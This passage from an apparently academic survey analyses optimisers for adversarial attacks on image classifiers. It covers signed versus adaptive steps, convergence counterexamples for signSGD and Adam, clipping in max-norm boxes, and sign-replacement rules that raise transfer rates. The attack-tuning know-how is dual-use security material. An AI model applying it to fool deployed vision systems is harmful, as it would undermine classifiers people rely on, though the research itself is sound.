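where $\Delta$ is the initial gap between the loss and its minimum, and $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Both improve at the same rate with $T$, and the signed guarantee has the smaller constant. These are upper limits, though, so they don't prove that signed descent is faster. In the language-model comparisons described earlier, Adam usually beat Signum.

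### Acceleration

Xie and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone should then prefer the more complicated adaptive method. As part of their answer, they combine AdaGrad-type multipliers with Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at a blend of the current point and a running average of earlier ones. For convex losses without noise, the gap between the loss and its minimum then shrinks in proportion to $\Lambda D^2/T^2$, where $D$ is the greatest distance from the minimum point in max norm and is at most $2\varepsilon$ in an attacker's box.

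Ordinary max-norm smoothness does not permit this rate. Xie and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Cristóbal Guzmán and Arkadi Nemirovski, under which no method that relies on gradients can improve on roughly $1/T$ in the worst case. (A later passage in their paper gives the limit as $1/\log T$, which is probably a misprint, since known methods already reach $1/T$.)

The obstacle is that acceleration relies on averaging, which may not reduce the L1 norm. The vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ each have length 1 in both the L1 and L2 norms. Their average has an L2 norm of 0.58, but its L1 norm is still 1.

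This advantage is unlikely to help an attacker much. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $\Lambda D^2/T^2$ is smaller than $L_\infty D^2/T$ only when $T$ exceeds $\Lambda/L_\infty$. A ten-step attack would benefit if the ratio were below ten, but a ratio of 500, as for the ImageNet logits, would require more than 500 steps. The theorem also requires a concave loss, because the attacker maximises it, but Singla and colleagues showed that the cross-entropy of a ReLU network is convex within each linear piece.

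### Ten steps with exact gradients

Transfer attacks often run for about ten steps, and *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses ten in its main image-classification tests. Adam's default $\beta_2$ of 0.999 averages squared gradients over roughly $1/(1-0.999) = 1{,}000$ steps. At the tenth step, the first squared gradient still counts for 99.1% as much as the newest. With bias correction, the divisor is then almost exactly the root of the plain average of all squared gradients. Ten steps are therefore too few for Adam to discount old gradients noticeably, which is the main difference between its divisor and AdaGrad's in a long training run. Without momentum, the longest possible move at the tenth step is also only about $3.2\alpha$, compared with about $32\alpha$ in a long run.

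Bias correction matters more in such a short attack than in training. If an attacker runs RMSProp with a decay rate of 0.999, no bias correction and a step size of $\varepsilon/10$, the first step is 32 times too long, or 3.2 times the whole budget. Clipping then moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its range, so the first step is equivalent to FGSM. If the size of the gradient stays constant, the tenth step is still as long as the whole budget.

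Convergence rates are also less useful to an attacker who takes only a few steps. They describe how error shrinks as $T$ grows, but at ten steps the hidden constants and the starting point may matter more than the difference between $1/T$ and $1/T^2$.

In training, RMSProp's running average of squared gradients helps to control mini-batch noise. A white-box attacker has less reason to use past gradients, because the exact gradient of a fixed network at a fixed image has no such noise.

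Xie and colleagues (2024) get their best guarantee from signed descent when gradients are exact, and from RMSProp with $1-\beta_2$ proportional to $(\log T)/T$ over $T$ steps when gradients are noisy. If the constant of proportionality were 1, $\beta_2$ would be about 0.77 for a ten-step run, 0.95 for 100 steps and 0.999 for about 9,000 steps. These figures are rough because the theorem doesn't fix the constant, but they suggest that an attacker shouldn't copy $\beta_2$ from training without testing it.

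Averaging the gradients themselves is also unnecessary in theory. In the analysis of signed momentum by Xie and colleagues (2025), when there is no noise, it is best to put all the weight on the current gradient, which reduces the method to plain signed descent. Yet MI-FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM when its gradients are exact, so its momentum must do something other than average out sampling noise. Dong and colleagues' explanation is that momentum avoids maxima specific to the surrogate model, an effect these theorems do not cover.

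Gradients become noisy again when an attacker adds randomness, for example by resizing and padding the image at random before each gradient computation, or has to estimate gradients from queries. The effect on signed momentum then depends on how the noise is distributed among the coordinates. Xie and colleagues (2025) construct a worst case in which the noise is limited only in total L1 size, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows with $\sqrt d$. As with acceleration, this happens because when each gradient has noise in a different pixel value, averaging spreads the noise out without reducing its L1 norm. The dependence on $d$ disappears if a single set of weights for the coordinates keeps the noise small everywhere.

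### A wrong label is not a stationary point

The non-convex guarantees above ensure that the optimiser reaches a nearly stationary point, where the gradient is small. That is a reasonable goal in training but a poor one for an attack. Carlini and Wagner measured a tiny gradient at the original image and a far larger one at the adversarial example, so by this criterion the attack starts near its goal and moves away from it.

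The box makes the gradient's size an even worse measure. On a linear loss, FGSM reaches the best allowed image, which is a corner of the box, but the gradient there is as large as it was at the start and still points outwards. A better measure is how much the linear approximation to the loss could still rise inside the box, which is zero at that corner.

An attacker may not need the allowed image with the highest loss. An untargeted white-box attack can stop once the loss has risen enough for another class to overtake the correct one. An optimiser that raises the loss quickly at first but then fluctuates could reach that point sooner than one that eventually settles at a higher loss.

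In a transfer attack, further progress on the surrogate can make the examples transfer less well. When Tao and colleagues (2026) built I-FGSM examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, the share that also fooled Inception v3 fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with 20. With ten steps, 99.7% of the examples already fooled ResNet-50, which left almost nothing to gain on the surrogate. They attribute the fall partly to step sizes that do not shrink, but they also report overfitting to the surrogate. Faster convergence to a maximum of the surrogate's loss would not fix overfitting and might make it worse.

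### Clipping with weighted distances

One difference that could have separated the two families disappears in a box, where AdaGrad's weighted distance gives the same projection as the ordinary one. To see why, suppose that the step has led to $u$ and that coordinate $i$ may lie anywhere from $l_i$ to $r_i$. The projection solves

$$\min_z \; \sum_i w_i (z_i - u_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_i \le z_i \le r_i , \qquad w_i > 0 .$$

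Each term and each limit involves only one coordinate, so the attacker can minimise the terms separately. The weight $w_i$ scales a term but doesn't change where its minimum is. The minimum is at $u_i$ if $u_i$ lies within the limits and at the nearer limit otherwise, which is ordinary clipping. The argument also covers the valid pixel range, since the intersection of two overlapping axis-aligned boxes is also a box.

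Other budgets lack this property. If the allowed set is a disc of radius 1 and a step ends at $(1, 1)$, the nearest allowed point with equal weights is $(0.71, 0.71)$. With weights of 1 and 4 it is about $(0.55, 0.83)$, because changes to the second coordinate add more to the distance. Even in a box, clipping may not give the nearest point if the distance includes products between coordinates, as in full-matrix AdaGrad.

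An attacker with a max-norm budget can therefore replace the sign with AdaGrad's multipliers and leave the clipping unchanged, as Tao and colleagues (2023) and Tao and colleagues (2025) do. Tao and colleagues (2025) point out that this makes clipping essential, because steps with adaptive lengths can exceed the budget.

*The Power of Decaying Steps* defines the weighted projection correctly but then prints a different formula for computing it. With $D_t$ for the diagonal matrix of multipliers, the formula is

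$$\mathrm{Clip}\big[D_t^{-1/2}\, u\big] ,$$

which rescales the point before clipping it. Suppose that a pixel value was originally 100, the budget is 16, and the attack has moved it to 104. If the next step leaves it there, the projection should return 104. With a multiplier of ¼, the printed formula doubles the value to 208 and clips it to 116. This contradicts a lemma in the paper's own proof, by which projection leaves an allowed point where it is. A correct version would stretch the box by the same factors as the point, clip, and then undo the stretching, which again amounts to ordinary clipping.

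The convergence proof relies on the definition and the lemma, so this error does not affect it. The error would also make little difference to the algorithm as printed. Every multiplier starts at 1 and falls only if the accumulated gradient for that pixel value exceeds 1 in size. Since the algorithm divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it, at most nine multipliers can fall in a ten-step attack.

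## When signed steps fail to converge

A signed step has the same length however small the gradient is, so a signed method with a fixed step cannot slow down as it approaches an optimum. For example, the function $x^2/2$ has gradient $x$ and a minimum at 0. With a step of 0.4 and a start at 1, signed descent moves to 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, and then alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. Gradient descent with the same step size multiplies $x$ by 0.6 each time, so it reaches 0.006 after ten steps and keeps approaching 0. An attacker maximising $-x^2/2$ would make the same moves.

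The effective step size explains the difference. It is always 0.4 for gradient descent, but $0.4/|x|$ for signed descent. The signed step size is therefore 0.4 at the start, 0.67 at $x = 0.6$ and 2 at $x = 0.2$, and it grows without limit as the gradient vanishes. On this function, a gradient step of size $s$ multiplies $x$ by $1-s$, so it brings $x$ closer to the minimum only if $s$ is below 2. At 2 it flips the sign of $x$, and above 2 it moves $x$ further away.

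From most other starting points, signed descent eventually alternates between two points 0.4 apart, one on each side of the minimum. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent*, give a two-variable version in which signed descent fails to converge for any fixed step $\alpha$, so a shorter step shrinks the oscillation but does not remove it. A step that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ does converge, though more slowly than gradient descent.

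Li and colleagues prefer to multiply the signed step by the L1 norm of the gradient. All coordinates still move equally far, but the distance shrinks near the optimum. They prove that the gap to the minimum falls by a constant factor per step on strongly convex losses that are smooth in the max norm, if $\alpha$ is below $2/L_\infty$. The scaling could backfire in an attack, because the tiny gradients near the original image would make the first steps the shortest.

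### Three problems that defeat signed descent

Oscillation near an optimum does little harm if the step is short. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) presents three convex problems on which signed descent does much worse.

Signed descent can fail even on a linear loss when the gradients are random. One example is minimising $x/4$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, where the answer is −1. Each step uses a random gradient, which is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Its average is the true gradient, 1/4, so gradient descent moves the right way on average. But its sign is wrong three times out of four, so signed descent drifts towards 1, the worst point. Averaging three random gradients before taking the sign would make the sign right 58% of the time, but averaging six would make it right only 47% of the time.

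**A valley with a crease.** The function is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = c\,|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|, \qquad 0 < c < 1,$$

with its minimum at the origin. The valley floor is the line $x_1 = x_2$, which slopes gently down to the origin between steep sides. Suppose that $c = 0.4$, the step is 0.4 and the start is $(1.5, 0.5)$. The gradient there is $(1.4, -0.6)$ and its sign is $(1, -1)$. Signed descent moves to $(1.1, 0.9)$, crosses the floor to $(0.7, 1.3)$ and then alternates between these two points. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ stays at 2, so the loss can never fall below 0.8, whatever the step lengths. A raw step would reduce the sum, because 1.4 and −0.6 do not cancel.

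Karimireddy and colleagues start at $(1, 1)$, which is on the crease. If the software returns 0 for the sign of 0, signed descent moves straight toward the minimum from there, so the example needs a starting point off the crease.

**Least squares with random gradients.** The function is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2(x_1 - x_2)^2 + 2c^2(x_1 + x_2)^2,$$

a smooth version of the same valley. Karimireddy and colleagues write it as a sum of two squares and compute the gradient of one, chosen at random. Each of these gradients has the sign $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, so once again $x_1 + x_2$ never changes.

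| Problem | Needs random gradients? | Needs a non-smooth function? | Needs an unconstrained domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear loss | Yes | No | No, it uses an interval |
| Creased valley | No | Yes, if steps may shrink | No |
| Least squares | Yes, if steps may shrink | No | No |

The creased valley and the least-squares problem are defined on the whole plane, but confining the method to a large enough box around its starting point would not change its steps, because it stays in a small region.

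In *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods*, Safaryan and Richtárik (2019) traced the failures with random gradients to how often the gradient's sign is wrong. They prove that signed descent converges on smooth losses, with suitable step sizes, if every coordinate of the random gradient has the right sign more than half the time. In the linear problem the sign is right only a quarter of the time. In the least-squares problem it is right at most half the time throughout a cone-shaped region around the valley floor, and signed steps from outside that region lead back towards it.

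An attacker with exact gradients for a fixed model always has the right sign. On the linear loss, signed steps would therefore move the value straight to −1, where the clip would hold it. That failure matters only for attacks that randomise the image or estimate gradients from queries.

The creased valley could be a problem for any white-box attack. Because an attacker maximises, the valley becomes a creased ridge. A ReLU network can produce such a ridge because $-|u|$ is minus the sum of two ReLUs, one applied to $u$ and one to $-u$. A signed attack could zigzag across the ridge without climbing along it. Karimireddy and colleagues tested their ideas on training, so their experiments do not show how common such ridges are in image space.

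Exact gradients help signed descent on the least-squares problem only if the steps are short enough. With $c = 0.1$, the sign of the exact gradient points along the valley only in the strip where $|x_1 - x_2|$ is less than 1% of $|x_1 + x_2|$. From $(1.5, 0.5)$ with a step of 0.4, signed descent ends up jumping back and forth across this strip, between the same two points as before. A step below 0.02 would be too short to jump across it.

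Momentum may also help. In the creased valley, the first three gradients sum to $(2.2, 0.2)$. Both components are positive, so an MI-FGSM-style update with a decay factor of 1 turns towards the minimum at the third step. Karimireddy and colleagues say their counterexamples extend to signed descent with momentum, but this one would need different numbers to do so.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

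For a loss that is smooth in the max norm, a signed step of length $\alpha$ lowers the loss by at least $\alpha\|g\|_1 - L_\infty\alpha^2/2$, as shown earlier. Over $T$ steps the loss cannot fall by more than $\Delta$, the initial gap to its minimum. Adding up the guaranteed decreases and dividing by $T\alpha$ gives the theorem of Xie and colleagues (2024):

$$\min_{t \le T} \|g_t\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{T\alpha} + \frac{L_\infty \alpha}{2} .$$

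More steps reduce the first term but not the second. For $x^2/2$, $L_\infty$ is 1, so a step of 0.4 leaves a floor of 0.2, which equals the size of the gradient at the two points between which signed descent alternates. On the least-squares problem, $L_\infty$ is 16 and the floor is 3.2. The gradient's L1 norm there never falls below 1.6, so the method can stay far from the minimum without contradicting the theorem. The theorem does not cover the creased valley, which has no finite $L_\infty$.

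Both terms shrink only if the step size depends on the length of the run, $T$. With the best choice, $\alpha = \sqrt{2\Delta/(TL_\infty)}$, the bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the rate given earlier. Balles and colleagues obtain the same rate with a step size of $\|g\|_1/L_\infty$, which the attacker can set without knowing $T$ or $\Delta$.

The usual I-FGSM step size, $\varepsilon/T$, shrinks too fast for this theorem to guarantee convergence. The first term of the bound becomes $\Delta/\varepsilon$, which does not fall as $T$ grows, because the image can move only $\varepsilon$ in total however many steps the attacker takes.

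The theorem also ignores the box. But the same argument works for the measure suggested earlier, the amount by which the linear approximation could still rise inside the box. Let $r_i$ be the distance that pixel value $i$ can still move in the direction of its gradient's sign. The measure is then

$$G = \sum_i |g_i|\, r_i .$$

A clipped signed step moves the value by $\alpha$ or by $r_i$, whichever is smaller. Since $r_i$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, this is at least $\alpha r_i/(2\varepsilon)$ for any step up to $2\varepsilon$. The loss therefore rises by at least $\alpha G/(2\varepsilon) - L_\infty\alpha^2/2$, and adding up as before gives

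$$\min_{t \le T} G_t \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon\Delta}{T\alpha} + \varepsilon L_\infty \alpha ,$$

where $\Delta$ is now the most that the loss can rise inside the box. Clipped signed ascent with exact gradients thus approaches a stationary point of the boxed problem if the loss is smooth and the step is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. That point may still be a poor local maximum or a saddle.

### Error feedback

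Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy for signed descent, error feedback, keeps a record of what the sign discards. With $e_t$ for the record, which starts at zero, and $\gamma$ for the step size, each step computes

$$p_t = \gamma g_t + e_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\|p_t\|_1}{d}\,\mathrm{sign}(p_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = p_t - \frac{\|p_t\|_1}{d}\,\mathrm{sign}(p_t) .$$

The method adds the discarded part of earlier steps to the new gradient to get $p_t$. It takes the sign of $p_t$ and scales it by the average absolute value of the coordinates of $p_t$. It then stores the difference between $p_t$ and the step it took.

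In the creased valley with $c = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the first $p_t$ is $(0.56, -0.24)$. The method subtracts $(0.4, -0.4)$ from the current point, as signed descent would, and stores the remainder $(0.16, 0.16)$, which points along the valley floor. After the second step, the stored remainder is $(0.32, 0.32)$. At the third step, $p_t$ is $(0.08, 0.88)$, so both coordinates decrease by 0.48 and the method leaves the line where signed descent was stuck.

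Karimireddy and colleagues prove that error feedback gives signed steps the same convergence rate as stochastic gradient descent, on both smooth non-convex losses and non-smooth convex losses. The cosine between $p_t$ and its sign measures how well the sign represents $p_t$. A low cosine has a lasting effect on convergence when the loss is non-smooth, but on smooth losses it affects only a term that soon becomes negligible.

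They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with mini-batches of 8. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum reached 74.9% test accuracy, error feedback finished 0.6 points lower, and signed steps scaled by the gradient's L1 norm finished 36.4 points lower. With batches of 128, error feedback was 0.9 points behind and the scaled signed steps were 2.2 points behind. The L1 scaling restores the gradient's size but not its direction, and the large gap with small batches suggests that losing the direction does more harm when gradients are noisy.

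An attacker has less to gain from error feedback. Let $z_t = x_t - e_t$ be the current point minus the record. The formulas above then imply that $z_{t+1} = z_t - \gamma g_t$, which is a raw gradient step except that the gradient is computed at $x_t$ instead of $z_t$. Li and colleagues leave error feedback out of their study because computing the gradient at $z_t$ would make the method exactly gradient descent. An attacker who uses error feedback therefore gets a delayed version of the raw-gradient attack, with the same slow progress where gradients are small.

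### When the best image is a corner

Signed steps work best when each partial derivative of the loss keeps its sign throughout the box. Moving pixel value $i$ in one direction then always raises the loss, whatever the other values are. Starting from any allowed image, the attacker can move the values one at a time to the edges that lie in their loss-raising directions, and each move raises the loss. The corner where all the values are at those edges therefore has the highest loss of any allowed image.

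Clipped signed steps go straight there. Each value moves by $\alpha$ towards its favourable edge at every step, and the furthest it can start from that edge is $2\varepsilon$. The attack reaches the corner in at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{2\varepsilon}{\alpha} \right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the clip keeps it there. The loss does not have to be linear, smooth or concave, and the sizes of the gradients, which decide how long raw steps take, make no difference.

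Mądry and colleagues' training attack on CIFAR-10 has a budget of 8 and steps of 2, so a value would need up to eight steps to reach the edge of the budget. They used seven, which would leave about an eighth of the values slightly short after a uniformly random start. Their MNIST attack would need up to 60 steps but used 40, so about a third of the values would fall short.

The argument also works for each pixel value separately. If one value's derivative keeps its sign throughout the box, that value reaches its edge in the same number of steps and stays there, even if others oscillate. Only values whose derivative changes sign somewhere in the box can therefore fail to converge. An example is a value whose best setting lies inside the box, as in $-x^2/2$.

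A saddle can cause the same trouble when the best image is a corner. Suppose the loss is $x_1x_2$, each variable ranges from −1 to 1, and the step is 0.2. Signed ascent from $(0.1, -0.12)$ alternates forever between that point and $(-0.1, 0.08)$, although the loss is highest at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$.

Oscillation probably affects only a minority of pixel values in practice, since most were at the edge of the allowed range after seven signed steps in Yang and colleagues' test. An attacker can reduce oscillation in the rest by shortening the steps when progress stalls, as Auto-PGD does.

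### Adam can fail too

Replacing the sign with Adam does not guarantee convergence. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives an example in which $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and the loss is a straight line whose slope cycles through $C$, −1 and −1. If $C$ is above 2, the slopes in each cycle add up to a positive number, so the best fixed choice is $x = -1$. With no momentum and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$, Adam goes to $x = 1$, the worst point.

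The table shows the movement in one cycle for $C = 3$, in units of the step size, once the running averages have settled. Momentum is off throughout. A positive total means movement towards the worst point. AMSGrad is Reddi and colleagues' modified version of Adam.

| Method | Slope 3 | Slope −1 | Slope −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Signed descent | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
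| Adam, β₂ = 0.1 | −1.05 | +0.76 | +0.97 | +0.68 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −1.57 | +0.52 | +0.52 | −0.52 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.1 | −1.05 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

When Adam averages squared gradients over only a few steps, it divides a large gradient by a large number, but that gradient soon drops out of the average, so the small gradients that follow get much larger multipliers. Signed descent is the extreme case because it divides each gradient by its own magnitude, with no averaging over past steps. Kingma and Ba's original convergence proof for Adam assumed that effective step sizes never grow.

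A long memory helps when $C$ is 3, but *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) proves that for any fixed decay rates, some $C$ slightly above 2 still sends Adam to the worst point. The result holds when the three slopes come in random order, and a version covers AdamW and several other optimisers. The harm may be slight, because Adam's average loss exceeds the best possible by only $\tfrac{2}{3}(C-2)$.

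Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, object that in such examples the problem is chosen after the decay rates, whereas engineers tune the decay rates to a given problem. They prove that when the problem is fixed first, Adam gets close to a stationary point if $\beta_2$ is large enough, but can diverge if $\beta_2$ is small. The divergence result also covers signed descent, but it requires at least three mini-batches with different gradients. An attacker with the exact gradient of a fixed model has the equivalent of only one mini-batch.

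Adam can also oscillate when gradients are exact. Bock and Weiß (2022), in *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer*, show that Adam can cycle between two points for every choice of its settings, even on quadratic functions. *A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms* (2018) finds oscillations that never die out and concludes that the step size has to shrink.

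In *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Adam with a fixed learning rate on $x^2/2$. It converged smoothly at first, but as the gradient vanished, the running average of squared gradients also shrank, and the effective step size grew until the loss jumped up again. Momentum with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ delays the jump by raising the highest stable effective step size from 2 to 38, but does not prevent it. On $x^4/4$, the curvature also vanishes at the minimum, so a growing effective step size helps, and Adam converged faster than gradient descent. Signed descent with a fixed learning rate cannot converge on either function.

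Any of these methods can fail if the step is too long. For every choice of decay rates and fixed step size, *Divergence of the ADAM algorithm with fixed-stepsize* (Toint, 2023) constructs a smooth non-convex function whose gradient is −1 at every point Adam visits, so Adam keeps moving in the same direction forever. Since the gradient always has size 1, signed descent and plain gradient descent with the same step size would visit the same points, so the example is not evidence against dividing by gradient magnitudes.

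AMSGrad removes the growth directly. It keeps the largest value that Adam's average of squared gradients has reached in each coordinate,

$$\hat v_t = \max(\hat v_{t-1}, v_t),$$

and divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. The divisor never falls, so with a constant or shrinking $\alpha$ the effective step size never rises. With both of Adam's memories off, the opening example shows the effect clearly. The largest gradient is the first one, which is 1, so the divisor stays at 1 and AMSGrad becomes gradient descent with a step size of 0.4.

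Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a mistake in Reddi and colleagues' convergence proof for AMSGrad and supplied a corrected one. The corrected proof applies to convex losses. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem with random gradients on which AMSGrad can converge to a local maximum of the loss it is meant to minimise.

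The rule that makes AMSGrad stable may also slow a short attack, because one large early gradient permanently lowers a pixel value's multiplier, even if the value's best setting is at the edge of the box.

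## Steps that keep part of the gradient's magnitude

Between the signed step and the raw gradient step lies a family of updates that raise the size of each gradient coordinate to a power $k$:

$$u_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1 .$$

The update multiplies each gradient coordinate $g_i$ by $|g_i|^{k-1}$, which acts as a diagonal preconditioner. Setting $k = 0$ gives the signed step, and $k = 1$ gives the raw gradient. At $k = 0.5$, a pixel value whose gradient is 100 times smaller than another's moves a tenth as far.

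In this example, the gradient is $g = (4, 1, -0.25, 0.01)$, the budget is 8, and each step is scaled so that its largest coordinate has absolute value 8.

| k | Step | Gain on a linear loss | Cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8, 8, −8, 8) | 42.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | (8, 4, −2, 0.4) | 36.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | (8, 2, −0.5, 0.02) | 34.1 | 1 |

A larger $k$ brings the step's direction closer to the gradient's but increases the loss less, because coordinates with small gradients use less of the range the box allows, as in the earlier four-coordinate example.

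### Lp budgets and Padam

Each member of the family is the best step on a linear loss for some budget. The Lp norm of a perturbation is $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which is Euclidean length at $p = 2$ and approaches the max norm as $p$ grows. Hölder's inequality gives

$$g^\top \delta \le \|g\|_q\, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

with equality when the signs agree and $|\delta_i|^p$ is proportional to $|g_i|^q$. The best perturbation of Lp norm $\varepsilon$ is therefore

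$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad k = q - 1 = \frac{1}{p-1} .$$

An L2 budget gives $k = 1$, an L3 budget gives $k = 0.5$, and a max-norm budget gives $k = 0$. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and use it to train robust networks.

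Padam, a partially adaptive version of Adam, leads to the same family. Adam divides by the square root of its running average of squared gradients, $v_t^{1/2}$, while Padam divides by $v_t^{\,r}$, with $r$ between 0 and ½. Without memory, $v_t$ is just the current squared gradient, and

$$\frac{g_i}{(g_i^2)^r} = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1-2r} .$$

So $k = 1 - 2r$. Adam's $r = ½$ gives the signed step, and $r = ¼$ gives the best step for an L3 budget.

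For any $k$ above 0, the overall size of the gradient affects the step length. Carlini and Wagner saw gradients grow by a factor of about half a million during an attack, which would make a step with $k = 0.5$ about 700 times longer. Attacks that keep magnitudes therefore need to normalise them, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do it.

### Three replacements for the sign in transfer attacks

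*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* replaces the signed step with a raw gradient step of the same L2 length:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\, \frac{\|\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\|_2}{\|g_t\|_2}\, g_t\Big) .$$

The argument for keeping some of the magnitude, as given earlier, is that on a linear loss a step along the gradient increases the loss at least as much as a signed step of the same L2 length. This holds only until clipping shortens the step, and the pixel values with the largest gradients can reach the edge of the box very quickly.

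A second variant lets the step's length differ from that of a signed step. It sorts the pixel values by gradient magnitude and scales the gradient so that the one with the $K$-th smallest magnitude moves by exactly $\alpha$. For ordinary target networks, $K$ was 120,000 out of 268,203, so before clipping, the step moved about 55% of pixel values further than a signed step would. If the gradient's coordinates followed a bell curve, the whole step would be about 70% longer than the signed one before clipping.

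The adversarial examples were built on four ordinary ImageNet networks, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16. The transfer rates below are averages over the 16 pairs of surrogate and ordinary target.

| | Signed step | Raw, equal L2 length | Raw, scaled by K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 27.7% | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| With momentum | 56.6% | 55.4% | 60.0% |

The gains are large without momentum. With momentum, the equal-length variant did worse than the sign step on 14 of the 16 pairs, although it gained about 3 points against adversarially trained targets. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* attributes the worse results to accumulated gradients so large that the clip cuts most pixel values. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because the rule divides by the gradient's length. Perhaps momentum keeps the direction so steady that the same pixel values repeatedly reach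 the clipping limit.

Both attacks had the same max-norm budget, but the non-sign attack could move more freely within it. The signed attack took steps of $\varepsilon/10$, so a pixel value needed all ten steps to reach the edge of the budget. Under the non-sign rule, a pixel value with a large gradient can reach the edge in a few steps and still move back. Longer steps might have given the signed attack some of the same gain. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues (2026) described earlier, I-FGSM's transfer rate more than doubled when it took two long steps instead of 20 short ones. The $K$ variant also had an advantage because $K$ was tuned on target networks used in the final comparison.

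In *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use the rank of each gradient coordinate instead of its size. They sort the coordinates by absolute value into 64 equal groups and multiply the signed step by 1/64 in the lowest group, 3/64 in the next, and so on up to 127/64. The weights average 1, so before clipping, the average change per pixel value is as large as with the plain sign, but the step's L2 length is about 15% greater.

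"Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks" argues against using the sign on the grounds that, if the surrogate and target networks have similar decision boundaries, a step closer to the surrogate's gradient should also be closer to the target's. On 1,000 images, the staircase raised the average cosine between the step and the surrogate's gradient from 0.64 to 0.84. The paper doesn't aim for a cosine of 1, on the view that this would fit the surrogate too closely.

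Zhang and colleagues mostly ran targeted attacks, building examples on three networks at once and testing them on a fourth. The staircase raised the average success rate of I-FGSM from 0.8% to 2.8%, and that of a version that randomly resizes and pads the image from 10.5% to 21.4%. With momentum alone, the change was again tiny, from 3.6% to 3.8%. The staircase also helped in white-box attacks on three robust networks, where it raised I-FGSM's success rate from 10.1% to 19.9%, so at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on transfer.

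WITCHcraft would be a good control for the staircase weights, because its random step lengths cover almost the same range. Comparing the two would show whether the ranks matter or whether unequal steps are enough.

Gradient rescaling, from Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, works on the logarithm of each gradient's size. It subtracts the mean of the logarithms, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and passes the result through a sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

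$$\mathrm{rescale}(g_i) = c\;\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log_2|g_i| - \mathrm{mean}}{s}\right).$$

Han and colleagues illustrate their rule with the gradient $(0.8,\, 10^{-8})$. The sign gives $(1, 1)$, although the second coordinate hardly matters, while their rule with $c = 2$ gives $(1.46, 0.54)$. But with only two coordinates, the rule gives those same two lengths for any pair of unequal sizes, including $(0.8, 0.4)$, so the example does not show that the rule accounts for how much smaller the second coordinate is.

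With many coordinates, the rule is a blend of the power family and the sign. If $G$ is the geometric mean of the gradient sizes, some algebra turns the sigmoid into

$$\frac{|g_i|^{\kappa}}{|g_i|^{\kappa} + G^{\kappa}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{s \ln 2} .$$

Coordinates whose gradient magnitude $|g_i|$ is well below $G$ move in proportion to $|g_i|^\kappa$. Those well above $G$ all move by nearly the same amount, as in a signed step. When the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, $\kappa$ is about 0.9, so the small coordinates get nearly a raw gradient step.

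Han and colleagues report a transfer rate of 82.0%, against 44.3% for MI-FGSM, on examples built on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4. The tested version also averages gradients at several randomly shifted images, which needs extra gradient computations at every step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rescaling. Their printed algorithm has no clip. Without one, a pixel value could move almost $2\varepsilon$ with $c = 2$ and steps of $\varepsilon/T$. The comparison is fair only if the code clips, which it may well do.

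| Step, before clipping | Average movement | L2 length | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | α | α√d | α |
| Raw, equal L2 length | Below α | α√d | Often many times α |
| Raw, scaled by K | Varies | Varies | Often many times α |
| Staircase | α | About 1.15 α√d | Just under 2α |
| Gradient rescaling, c = 2 | Roughly α | Varies | Under 2α |

No replacement can match the signed step in all three columns. These differences are legitimate because an attacker cares about whether the final image stays in the box, but they mean that the gains could come from longer steps for some pixel values as well as from a better direction.

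### How training on FGSM examples can collapse

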